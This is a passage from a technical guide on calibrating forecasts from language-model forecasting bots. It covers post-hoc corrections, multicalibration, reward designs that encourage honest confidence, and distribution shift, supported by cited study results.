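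A fitted correction partly follows luck, so it looks better on the questions used to fit it than it will on new ones. The invented bot shows how much this matters with 60 questions. The last column gives the score when each question's correction comes from the other 59:

| Correction | Brier score on the questions used for fitting | Brier score on left-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.203 | 0.203 |
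| Slope only (best value 0.67) | 0.199 | 0.206 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.188 | 0.208 |

Both corrections are slightly worse than leaving the forecasts alone, although isotonic regression looks like a big improvement in the middle column. The 95% interval for the slope runs from about 0.3 to 1.1, which includes 1, the slope that leaves forecasts unchanged. Using the AIA Forecaster's slope of 1.73 would have been worse still, with a score of 0.222.

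A small record of resolved questions can reveal only large miscalibration. For forecasts spread out like this bot's, the margin of error on a fitted slope is roughly ±3.8/√n, where n is the number of independent questions, which gives ±0.38 with 100 questions and ±0.17 with 500. A developer would need about 80 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that the right slope is 1.73 instead of 1, but about 800 if the right slope is 1.2.

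These rough minimums follow from the same kind of calculation. They are not experimental results:

| Method | Quantities fitted | Independent resolved questions |
|---|---|---|
| Capping | None | None, if the limits are mild |
| Fixed slope, such as 1.73 | None | About 80, to check the direction |
| Temperature scaling, or slope only | One | About 200 |
| Platt scaling with an offset | Two | About 300 |
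| Isotonic regression | Up to one per distinct forecast | 1,000 or more |

Isotonic regression needs so many questions because it estimates a separate frequency for each step. Estimating one frequency to within about 5 percentage points (one standard deviation) takes roughly 80 questions, and a useful curve may have ten steps or more. The AIA Forecaster results are consistent with this, as Platt scaling still did better than isotonic regression with 498 questions. All the minimums rise if the events are rare. A thousand questions of which only ten resolved "yes" provide little information about how to correct low probabilities.

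### Holding questions out

The most reliable way to test a correction is to fit it on earlier questions and score it on later ones, because in use it will be fitted on past questions and applied to new ones. With 500 questions, a developer might fit the correction on the first 350 and test it on the last 150. A developer with several candidate corrections should also choose among them using only the first 350.

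With fewer questions, cross-validation is better. The developer divides the questions into, say, ten parts, fits the correction on nine, scores it on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been used once for scoring. Leaving out one question at a time, as for the invented bot, is the extreme version.

Related questions have to stay together when the data is split between fitting a correction and testing it. If a question about a share price resolves after 7, 30 and 90 days, and only the 30-day forecast is left out of the fitting, the other two will reveal much of the answer. Murphy's test of Platt scaling left out one forecast at a time, and the paper warns that the results may be too optimistic for this reason.

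Early resolutions can also bias a fitted correction. A question about whether something will happen by December can resolve "yes" in March, but it can't resolve "no" until the deadline. If a developer fits a correction in June to the questions resolved so far, events that happened will be overrepresented, and the correction will push future forecasts too high. Using only questions whose deadlines have passed avoids this.

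After the test, the developer can refit the correction on all the questions before using it. The section on keeping forecasts calibrated covers when to refit it later. The correction is specific to the whole forecasting procedure, including the number of runs and how they are combined. A slope fitted to single runs will usually be too small for the average of ten runs, because averaging pulls the forecasts toward the middle.

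## Checking and correcting calibration group by group

A bot can be perfectly calibrated overall and still give the wrong probability on every kind of question it answers. Suppose it gives 70% to 400 questions, half about politics and half about sport. The political events happen 60% of the time and the sporting events 80% of the time, so together they happen 70% of the time. The errors cancel, as they did for forecaster B's winter and summer days, and the expected calibration error is zero.

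Plain Platt scaling can't fix this, because it turns every 70% into the same new number. A correction that also uses the topic can change the political forecasts to 60% and the sporting ones to 80%, which improves the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.20. All of that gain is in discrimination, since the overall calibration error was already zero. The correction can improve discrimination, which relabelling alone can't do, because the topic adds information that the forecast left out.

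Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, give a real example from Qwen3-8B. They had already corrected the model's confidence in its answers by topic. These are its answers to computer-security questions with a corrected confidence between 70% and 80%:

| Reasoning before the answer | Answers | Average confidence | Right |
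|---|---|---|---|
| Treated several answers as plausible | 34 | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| Did not | 53 | 76.4% | 90.6% |
| All | 87 | 76.1% | 74.7% |

The bottom row looks well calibrated, but the other two rows don't. The numbers are small, and the researchers could choose their example from 39 topics, so the typical hidden error is probably smaller than in this example.

### Choosing the groups

There are many ways to divide questions into groups:

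| Group by | How to assign a question | Why the errors might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | An existing category, or a model's answer to "Is this about medicine?" | The model knows some subjects better |
| Source | The website or database it came from | Sources ask different kinds of question |
| Time horizon | Days until the deadline | A bot may give similar chances for one week and for three months |
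| Language | The language of the question | Much of the training text is in English |
| Difficulty | A rating made before anyone knows the answer | Models tend to be overconfident on hard questions |
| Cluster | Software that puts similar texts together | It can find kinds of question that nobody thought to list |

To form clusters, a program converts each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A statistical model then groups similar embeddings together.

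Different models can also err in opposite directions on the same group. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight model families on multiple-choice questions in 15 languages in *Beyond the Final Layer*. LLaMA3's calibration error was 0.046 in English but averaged 0.231 in the other languages, where the researchers describe it as underconfident. Aya, a multilingual model, was overconfident in every language tested, including English. A correction that helped LLaMA3 in French could therefore make Aya's calibration in French worse.

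Some of LLaMA3's underconfidence may come from how the study measured it. The model was right 41% of the time outside English, so underconfidence of 23 points would mean an average confidence of about 18%. But the most likely of four options must have a probability of at least 25% if the four add up to 100%, so some of the probability may have gone to tokens other than the answer letters. Zhou and colleagues report that the gap between English and other languages persisted with other scoring methods.

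A group is useful for checking calibration only if its members can be identified before the outcome. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a forecaster predicts an 80% chance of rain in a city on each of ten days, and it rains on eight of them. The mayor complains that the forecasts were too high on the two sunny days. They were, but nobody could have identified those days in advance, so they are not a fair group to check.

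The group also has to be large enough to measure. With 25 questions given a probability of 70%, luck alone gives the observed frequency a standard deviation of 9 points, so a gap of 10 points is weak evidence of miscalibration.

Finally, the group should matter to someone's decision or help to find errors that affect one. Fedorova and colleagues call a topic such as medicine "externally important" because people need reliable probabilities there, whether or not the topic predicts mistakes. Groups based on a model's reasoning are "internally important" if they reveal errors that grouping by topic misses.

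### What multicalibration requires

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration to prevent a form of unfairness that ordinary calibration allows. For example, a lender could assign everyone in a poor community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. These forecasts would be calibrated for the community but would hurt members who were likely to repay. Multicalibration requires approximate calibration in every group on a list, and the groups may overlap. If the list includes "members with steady jobs", the lender can no longer assign them the community's average.

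Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, use a definition based on squared gaps. For a group g, let

K(g) = Σ (share of g's forecasts equal to p) × (p − observed frequency in g at p)²

where the sum runs over all the forecast values p. The forecaster is multicalibrated to within a tolerance α if, for every group on the list,

(share of all questions that are in g) × K(g) < α

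With a single group containing every question, this is ordinary calibration.

Because of the first factor, the definition is less strict for small groups. If α is 0.001, the typical error can be up to 4.5 points for a group with half of the questions, and up to 22 points for a group with 2% of them. Anyone who needs good forecasts for a small group should check its error directly.

### The algorithm, step by step

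The basic algorithm starts by rounding the forecasts to a fixed set of levels, then repeats these steps:

1. For each group and forecast level, compare the forecast with the observed frequency.
2. If every group is within the tolerance, stop.
3. Otherwise, find the group and level with the largest value of (share of all questions) × gap².
4. Shift those forecasts to their observed frequency, and round again.

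Suppose half of the 200 political questions resolve within a month, and the same is true of the 200 sporting ones. All 400 forecasts are still 70%, and these are the observed frequencies:

| | Within a month | Later | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| Sport | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Both | 60% | 80% | 70% |

The list has four groups: politics, sport, short questions and long questions. All four have a gap of 10 points at the start, so the algorithm can begin with any of them. If it starts with politics, it proceeds like this:

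| Shift | Forecasts changed | New forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 70% for everything | 0.2100 |
| 1 | Politics at 70% | 60% | 0.2050 |
| 2 | Long questions at 70% | 90% | 0.1950 |
| 3 | Short questions at 60% | 50% | 0.1925 |
| 4 | Long questions at 60% | 70% | 0.1900 |

After the first shift, only sporting questions remain at 70%, so the second shift affects only long sporting questions. The algorithm ends up with the right probability for all four combinations of topic and horizon, although none of these combinations was on the list.

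The procedure has to stop because every shift lowers the Brier score by (share of all questions) × gap². The second shift, for example, moved a quarter of the questions by 20 points, so it lowered the score by 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01. The score can't fall below zero, so there can only be so many shifts of a given size. There are about 1/α levels, so if a group's error exceeds α, at least one level must contribute roughly α² or more to that error. After allowing for rounding, Detommaso and colleagues give a limit of 4/α² shifts, which is 40,000 when the tolerance α is 0.01.

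As with any fitted correction, the improvement is certain only on the questions used for fitting.

### What it costs in data

If each frequency needs roughly 80 questions, as estimated earlier, checking four topics at five forecast levels takes about 1,600 evenly spread questions. The same questions can also be used to check three time horizons, because each question has both a topic and a horizon. Checking these overlapping groups takes fewer questions than checking every combination of topic and horizon, which would take 4,800. But the algorithm can still end up shifting the forecasts for small combinations, as in the example.

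Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give a simple upper bound on the number of examples needed, which grows in proportion to

log(number of groups) / (α⁶γ⁶)

Here α is the largest gap they allow and γ is the smallest group's share of the questions. Going from 10 groups to 100 only doubles the bound, but halving the smallest group multiplies it by 64. They also show how to improve this bound, so the exact powers matter less than the difference between adding groups and shrinking the smallest one.

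*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that multicalibration can need more data than overall calibration, even with the best possible method. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as many examples for overall calibration, and more than that for multicalibration when the list of groups is long enough.

### Results for language models

Detommaso and colleagues brought multicalibration to language models in 2024. They tested four models, including Mistral-7B, on six sets of questions with known answers, starting from the P(True) score described earlier. They formed groups in two ways, by clustering the questions and by having a language model assign categories. The table shows results for MMLU, a test covering many school and professional subjects. The last column is the average of K(g) over 16 subjects:

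| Correction | Uses groups? | Brier score | Error within subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.305 | 0.091 |
| Observed frequency in each bin | No | 0.230 | 0.032 |
| Platt-style scaling | No | 0.228 | 0.027 |
| Logistic regression with a term for each group | Yes | 0.224 | 0.027 |
| Basic multicalibration algorithm | Yes | 0.252 | 0.041 |
| Multicalibration with safeguards | Yes | 0.225 | 0.023 |

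Most of the improvement came from correcting the scores at all, and the choice of method added less. The basic multicalibration algorithm did worse than simple binning on all six sets of questions because it fitted noise in small groups. The safeguarded version adjusts larger sets of forecasts at a time, such as everything at or above 70%, and adjusts each set with a Platt-style correction instead of a constant shift. It stops when the score on separate validation questions no longer improves or when the next set is too small. It had a lower error than Platt-style scaling in every subject, but its Brier scores were at most about 0.004 better on any of the six sets.

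Fedorova and colleagues got larger gains by adding groups based on the model's written reasoning. They used Qwen3-8B's answers to four sets of questions and formed between 27 and 42 topic clusters for each set. A second model, Gemma4-31B, then read each piece of reasoning and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, corrected an earlier claim or checked a step. These are the Brier scores on held-out questions:

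| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| One correction for all questions | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Adding the reasoning groups to the topic groups lowered the score by between 4.5% and 15.0%. Calibration within topics didn't consistently improve, and on MMLU the average error rose from 0.008 to 0.010, so the gain comes mainly from better discrimination. Just measuring the length of the reasoning and counting phrases such as "perhaps" and "I think" gave part of the benefit. Combining these measures with topics gave a score of 0.118 on MMLU.

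Reasoning groups can't always replace topic groups. On PopQA, where the model got only 21% of the questions right, a single correction left a typical error of 66 points in the worst topic. Reasoning groups reduced that to 44 points and topic groups to 30. These figures are noisy because the smallest topics had only about 40 test questions.

Both studies concern a model's confidence in its own answers. A forecasting bot could form similar groups from its research, for example by recording whether it found an article from the past week, but these results don't show how much that would help. (A later section covers what happens when the mix of groups changes.)

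### Separate offsets, pulled toward a common value

Few forecasting records contain thousands of resolved questions. Hierarchical Platt scaling is a less demanding alternative, which Murphy used for the nine sources of ForecastBench questions:

corrected log-odds = a × log-odds + b + δₛ

The slope a and offset b are the same for all questions, while δₛ is an extra offset for source s. Fitting minimises the log loss plus a penalty of λ × Σδₛ², with λ set to 1. The penalty pulls each δₛ toward zero, which moves each source's correction toward the common one. Corrections for sources with little data move the most, as in the earlier blend of narrow and broad reference classes.

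Suppose a bot gave 70% to a set of events from one source, 90% of them happened, and the common correction leaves forecasts unchanged. If the penalty is added to the total log loss, the source's offset raises the 70% to 80% with 10 such questions and to 88% with 100. Without the penalty, the offset would raise it to 90% in either case.

In Murphy's preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, the source offsets improved on plain Platt scaling by 0.26 points on the Brier Index when the model saw the market price and by 0.32 when it didn't. These gains amount to an improvement of only about 0.002 in Brier score. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the offsets gave no clear overall gain either.

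An offset also can't fully fix differences such as the overconfidence on Polymarket and underconfidence on DBnomics. If a source's 90% forecasts come true 80% of the time and its 10% forecasts come true 20% of the time, an offset that corrects one end makes the other worse. That source needs its own slope, which a developer could pull toward the common slope in the same way.

Hierarchical scaling fits far fewer quantities than multicalibration (11 in Murphy's case), but its guarantee is weaker. Without the penalty, it would make the average forecast in each source match the observed frequency, but forecasts at particular levels could still be too high or too low. With a few hundred resolved questions, hierarchical scaling is usually the better choice. The regression with a term for each group works in much the same way, and in 2024 it did about as well as safeguarded multicalibration on the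 Brier score.

### What can go wrong

Searching through many groups tends to turn up gaps that are due to luck. Suppose a perfectly calibrated bot has 100 combinations of group and level, each with 20 forecasts of 70%. On average, about eight of the combinations will show a gap of 20 points or more, and the basic algorithm would shift those first. A minimum group size, a penalty on offsets and a final test on held-out questions all reduce the damage from these unneeded corrections.

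Adding groups can make forecasts worse even without noise. Fedorova and colleagues construct a case with three equally common kinds of question, whose events happen 100%, 0% and 60% of the time. The initial forecasts are 20%, 80% and 20%. If the only group contains the first two kinds, the algorithm corrects both exactly and leaves the third alone. If a second group containing all the questions is added, the algorithm first raises both 20% forecasts to 80%. All three kinds then have the same forecast, their errors largely cancel, and the algorithm stops. The Brier score is 0.32, compared with 0.13 when only the first group is used. This example uses a very loose tolerance of 0.2, but it shows why a developer should test each added group.

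Another objection is that the list of groups is arbitrary, and that a developer could choose groups that make a bot look good. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues suggest including every large enough group that a simple rule can define, such as any combination of values for four attributes. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, that makes 77,520 possible groups. This removes much of the choice, although someone still has to pick the attributes. It also means more computation, because the algorithm has to search all those groups for the worst error.

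Multicalibration promises nothing about groups that aren't on the list, and correcting one group can harm another inside it. In the worked example, long political questions had the right forecast of 70% until the first shift lowered it to 60%. The algorithm repaired that only because time horizons were on the list. Listing topics and horizons separately isn't always enough either. Suppose the frequencies had been these:

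| | Within a month | Later | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Sport | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Both | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Every listed group now averages 70%, so the algorithm stops immediately, even though all four combinations are wrong by 10 points. It can find this error only if the list includes a group such as "short political questions".

### When every case is its own group

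If we keep adding finer groups, every case eventually has its own group. To be calibrated in all of these groups, a forecaster would have to give each case its true probability, given the information available. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that nobody can learn such perfect predictions from a small sample.

The algorithm can't calibrate the forecast for a single event by itself. A group containing only next month's election will have one outcome, so its observed frequency will be 0% or 100%. Shifting the forecast to match would record the result after the fact and wouldn't help forecast the following election. To learn anything about that later election, the developer has to group it with others and accept that they may differ in ways the group ignores.

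## Training models to report calibrated probabilities

The corrections in the last two sections change a model's probabilities after it has written them. A developer who can change the model itself can instead train it to write better probabilities, usually by reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question several times, a program gives each response a score called the reward, and the training software makes the model more likely to repeat the choices in high-scoring responses.

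Most training of reasoning models uses a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and "I don't know" gets 0, just like a confident mistake, so guessing is always a better strategy than admitting uncertainty. The reward also doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so the model gains nothing by lowering a stated 99% to an honest 60%.

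In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. Its accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. After training, its calibration error was 0.37, equal to the share of answers it got wrong, and its AUROC was 0.50. A model that wrote about 100% every time would get the same two figures. On six other sets of questions, the training hardly changed accuracy but raised the calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46.

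### What post-training does to token probabilities

OpenAI reported in 2023 that post-training had damaged the calibration of GPT-4's token probabilities. Later work suggests that reinforcement learning isn't the only kind of post-training that does this. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models in the ordinary way, by raising the probability of the right answer to each question. When they did this to Llama3-8B on multiple-choice science questions, its calibration error reached its lowest point early in training, then rose while accuracy improved only slightly.

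This can happen even though the method uses the log score, a proper scoring rule, because the model sees the same questions repeatedly and can memorise their answers. A probability near 100% is then justified on the training questions, though not on new ones. Xie and colleagues keep a copy of the early, better-calibrated model and penalise later versions for moving away from its predictions. A simpler precaution is to track calibration on held-out questions during training, along with accuracy.

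### A reward for being right and for knowing it

Damani and colleagues subtract a Brier penalty from the usual reward:

reward = c − (s − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and s is the confidence that the model states. If the answer has a probability q of being right, the expected reward is

q − [q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s²]
= q² − (s − q)²

The second term is zero when the model states s = q and lowers the average reward otherwise, so honest reporting maximizes the reward for any given answer. That maximum is q², which grows with q, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with an 80% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.64 if the model states 80%, and 0.60 if it states 100%. An answer with a 30% chance can't average more than 0.09.

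Without the correctness term, the model could get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and assigning it 0% confidence. With the term, doing so earns 0, which is less than the model would earn on average by giving an answer with some chance of being right and reporting that chance accurately.

The log score doesn't work in this formula because it penalizes uncertain answers too heavily. If the model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right and it reports that confidence honestly, it earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. It would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns 0. The same is true whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that giving correctness more weight never removes this problem completely.

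A model asked whether a given event will happen can't swap that event for an easier one, so the Brier or log score is enough by itself unless the forecast can alter the outcome. The next section covers that exception.

### Results with the combined reward

These are the results for the models trained on HotpotQA. "Elsewhere" is the average over the six other sets, which cover trivia, maths, science and common sense:

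| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 53.9% | 0.38 |
| Correctness only, with a second model rating the answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
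| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The combined reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions and lowered accuracy only slightly. On unfamiliar questions it roughly halved the error to 0.21, which is still large. The second model did almost as well, but using it means training and running two models.

The combined reward did less well in the same comparison on maths. After training on 15,000 problems, the model given the combined reward had the same calibration error as the second model (0.10), but was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.67 against 0.78).

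The combined-reward model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the correctness-only model for the same analysis only reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34, and the combined-reward model still had an error of 0.09 when told to skip the analysis.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

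*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state its probability of being right before it reasons and again after it has answered. If six of eight attempts at a question are right, the target for the first probability is 75% in all eight. The target for the second is 100% in the six right attempts and 0% in the two wrong ones. The reward includes the usual point for a right answer and a squared-error penalty for each probability.

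The researchers, at the AI company Cohere, trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on maths problems alone. They also retrained the models with simplified versions of earlier methods under the same conditions. These are the calibration errors of the 7B model, using the probability stated after reasoning wherever a method gives two:

| Test | CALIBER's accuracy | Correctness only | Combined reward | Best method with one probability | CALIBER |
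|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 78% | 0.211 | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.028 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 38% | 0.609 | 0.149 | 0.127 | 0.093 |
| TriviaQA | 63% | 0.317 | 0.161 | 0.121 | 0.082 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 5% | 0.789 | 0.546 | 0.464 | 0.296 |

The maths results probably overstate every method's performance somewhat, because Finlay and colleagues used the same test questions to choose which saved version of each model to evaluate. They did not use the other three tests to make that choice.

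CALIBER's improvement on unfamiliar questions is large, but it started from a very low level. On SimpleQA its Brier score was 0.163, while giving every answer a 5% chance would have scored better, at 0.048. On GPQA it scored 0.246, slightly worse than the 0.236 from always giving 38%. The 7B model's probabilities beat a constant only on TriviaQA and maths. However, nobody would know the right constant for a new kind of question in advance.

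The researchers swapped the two targets to test whether the matching mattered. The swapped 7B model had a slightly lower calibration error than CALIBER on maths (0.024 against 0.028), but a higher error on all three unfamiliar tests. The swapped 30B model had a higher error on all four tests. This supports the idea that the first probability should describe the question and the second the answer, although the comparison has no uncertainty intervals.

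### Numbers the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model writes. Wang and colleagues, who found that small reasoning models rarely state a confidence below 50%, show why this is hard to train away. In a simplified model, the push toward or away from a particular number is

(chance of writing the number) × (its expected reward − the average expected reward)

If a model writes "30%" only once in a thousand responses, training raises the chance of "30%" very slowly, even on questions where 30% is exactly right. In tests on Qwen3-8B, a calibration reward lowered the model's average calibration error, but its stated probabilities stayed bunched together and it didn't get better at ranking right answers above wrong ones during training.

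Their remedy, CalibSFT, first shows the model examples that use the whole confidence scale. It samples 50 responses to each question and replaces the confidence stated in each with the average of two numbers: the share of the 50 that were right, and 1 if that response was right or 0 if it was wrong. If 30 of the 50 were right, each right response gets 80% and each wrong one 30%, so the average across all 50 is still 60%. It then trains the model on equal numbers of examples at each confidence level. Wrong responses train the model only to state low confidence, while right ones also train its reasoning.

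Training this model with the combined reward gave a calibration error of 0.086 on maths, compared with 0.145 without the extra stage. On unfamiliar questions, the error fell from 0.312 to 0.182. Four other reward methods also improved, but all five were still far from calibrated on unfamiliar questions, with errors between 0.17 and 0.19.

### How a common normalisation causes overconfidence

Many developers train reasoning models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares a group of responses to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found that this division makes forecasts of chance events extremely overconfident.

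Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and the model gives 65% in one response and 75% in another. Both are off by 5 points, so training shouldn't favour either. These are their Brier penalties:

| Outcome | Chance | Penalty for 65% | Penalty for 75% | Which is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 70% | 0.1225 | 0.0625 | 75%, by 0.06 |
| Event doesn't happen | 30% | 0.4225 | 0.5625 | 65%, by 0.14 |

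The 75% forecast scores 0.06 better than the lower one 70% of the time and 0.14 worse the other 30%, so the gains and losses cancel exactly (0.7 × 0.06 = 0.3 × 0.14). Dividing by the standard deviation makes both margins the same size. The 75% forecast still scores better 70% of the time, but its losses are now no larger than its gains, so training pushes the model toward higher forecasts. The same happens with 75% and 85%, and so on to the top of the scale.

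Bereket and Leskovec trained with the log score, which has the same problem. Their first test used 20 categories of simulated event with known probabilities. With the division, the model gave the lowest available number, 1%, to every category with a true probability below 50%, and the highest, 99%, to every category above it. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether turning down a gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy was almost the same in both tests, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

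The remedy is to omit the division or use an algorithm without it. Damani et al. and Finlay et al. both omitted it. Wang et al. include it in their description of the usual training method, so it may have contributed to the bunching they found.

### Training on resolved questions

Training a forecaster takes thousands of questions about events, which are slow to write by hand. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated them automatically from daily news. For example, a program could turn a report that a rail strike began on 12 June into the question "Which union will strike first this summer?", with the answer taken from the report. The forecaster must answer using only earlier articles.

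Open-ended questions like this one avoid a bias in yes-or-no questions generated from news reports. News reports mostly describe things that happened, so a program that turns a report of a strike into "Will there be a strike by 15 June?" will produce too many questions with the answer "yes". A model trained on them would learn to give probabilities that are too high.

Date limits matter even more in training than in testing. If outcomes often leak to the model during training, the reward reinforces near-certain forecasts, and the model may remain just as certain in live use, when the outcomes aren't available. Chandak and colleagues therefore used a fixed archive of news both for writing the questions and for the forecaster's searches.

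They trained Qwen3 models on the resulting questions and tested them on events from May to August 2025. They report that OpenForecaster 8B matched much larger commercial models, and that training improved its accuracy, calibration and consistency. Training also improved calibration on standard benchmarks that don't involve forecasting.

However, training a model to forecast doesn't guarantee calibration. Eternis-Forecaster 8B, the news-trained model described earlier, was right only 70% of the time when it gave a probability of about 93%.

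Each question also supplies only one outcome, so the training signal is noisy. If an event has a 70% chance, forecasting 80% instead of 70% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.01. But on any single question, the 80% forecast scores better by 0.05 if the event happens and worse by 0.15 if it doesn't. It would take about 340 such questions for the average difference to reach twice its standard error. A model can combine what it learns from different questions, but it still needs many of them.

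### Learning from outcomes or from market prices

A prediction market's price is a less noisy training target than an outcome. If an event has a 70% chance, its outcome, recorded as 0 or 1, has a variance of 0.21. If market prices are typically off by 5 points, their variance is 0.0025, so one price is as informative as about 84 independent outcomes. The developer can also use prices for questions that haven't resolved yet, which avoids the wait and ensures that no article can reveal the outcome.

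A model trained on market prices also learns the market's mistakes. If traders consistently overrate long shots, the model will too, and training on more prices won't correct the error. Outcomes are noisy, but a model trained on enough of them can do better than the market. Outcomes are also available for questions that nobody trades on.

In one experiment in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, on school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75, treated as percentages. The model learned either from the true percentage or from a single random outcome drawn with that probability. After 512 examples, it gave the exact percentage about 75% of the time when trained on true percentages and 65% when trained on random outcomes. A model rewarded only for formatting its answers properly got about 67.5% exactly right, so training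 on random outcomes seems to have taught the model nothing useful.

Levy then trained models on the prices of the 512 most heavily traded Polymarket questions, giving them short summaries of the news. Levy scored forecasts by their expected log penalty (lower is better), treating the market price as the true probability. The 1.5B model improved from 1.66 to 0.42, compared with 0.62 for the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Levy didn't score these forecasts against actual outcomes, so the results don't show whether the models were calibrated. With longer summaries, Claude's forecasts improved much more than the small models'.

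Training on the outcomes of real questions failed in this study. The models settled on 50% for everything, which Levy attributes to noise. In a later note, Levy regrets keeping GRPO's division by the standard deviation and says it weakens the results on outcomes. That division pushes forecasts toward 0% or 100%, so it could well have spoiled the maths experiment, but it doesn't obviously explain why the models settled on 50%.

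The study therefore doesn't rule out learning from outcomes. Bereket and Leskovec got good calibration from single outcomes once they removed the division, and Chandak and colleagues report gains on real events. Training on prices first and outcomes afterwards would be a sensible compromise, but it is untested.

### Training or correcting afterwards

Platt scaling and similar corrections need a few hundred resolved questions and almost no computation. Damani and colleagues' training on HotpotQA used 640,000 responses, 32 for each of 20,000 questions. Neither they nor Finlay and colleagues included a simple correction of the model's stated confidence in their main comparisons, but their figures allow a rough estimate of its effect.

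After training on correctness alone, Finlay and colleagues' 30B model was right on 83% of the maths problems, and its scores imply that it wrote nearly 100% on every test. The simplest correction would relabel 100% as 83%. The "relabelled" column below is calculated from the model's accuracy, and the others are measured calibration errors:

| Test | Correctness only | Relabelled | Combined reward | CALIBER |
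|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.162 | about 0 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| GPQA | 0.400 | 0.23 | 0.130 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.418 | 0.26 | 0.144 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 0.942 | 0.78 | 0.437 | 0.399 |

On maths questions, where the correction was fitted, relabelling removes calibration error as effectively as training. But it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, so its Brier score would be about 0.139, worse than CALIBER's 0.115. On unfamiliar questions, the trained models are much better calibrated than relabelled ones, because they lower their confidence at least somewhat when they are likely to be wrong.

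A better correction might narrow the gap. In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA test, the correctness-only model's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly higher than the 0.69 of the combined-reward model's written confidence. The token probabilities were badly calibrated, with an error of 0.36, but Platt scaling is designed to fix that. After scaling, they might have done as well as the written confidence on questions like those used for fitting. They would probably have done worse on other kinds of questions, where their AUROC was 0.60 and the written confidence's was 0.68.

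Training can improve a model's discrimination, which is how well it separates events that will happen from those that won't. Correcting its probabilities afterwards can't do this, but a correction works with models that a developer can't retrain, and it takes seconds to refit. Developers can also combine the two, and a trained model may still need a correction if its developer averages the forecasts from several runs.

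A fair comparison of training and correction would start with one model and one set of resolved questions. One approach would use the questions to fit a correction and the remaining computing budget for extra runs per forecast. Another would use the questions for training, and a third would split them between training and correction. The comparison would test all three on the same later events and repeat the training several times to show how much the results vary. None of these studies does this, so for now a developer with a few hundred resolved questions should try the correction first, and consider training if the corrected forecasts still don't separate likely events from unlikely ones.

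## How calibration fails when conditions change

Corrections and training are both based on questions that have already resolved, so they help with new questions only to the extent that those resemble the old ones. Statisticians call any difference between the two sets "distribution shift." The right response depends on what has changed, which a worsening score alone doesn't show.

### A changed base rate

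Take 2,000 transport ballots, of which 20% lead to strikes. Suppose unions hold a rally before 60% of the ballots that lead to strikes and 35% of those that don't. Strikes then follow 30% of the ballots with a rally, and a calibrated bot that knows only about the rally forecasts 30%. Now prices rise and 35% of ballots lead to strikes, but rallies stay as common as before within each outcome:

| Strike rate | Rally, then a strike | Rally, no strike | Chance of a strike after a rally |
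|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 240 | 560 | 30% |
| 35% | 420 | 455 | 48% |

The bot's 30% should become 48%. Log-odds show why the same correction works for all its forecasts. Under Bayes' rule, evidence adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of the base rate. A rally is 0.60/0.35 = 1.71 times as likely before a strike as before a settlement, and the logarithm of 1.71 is 0.54:

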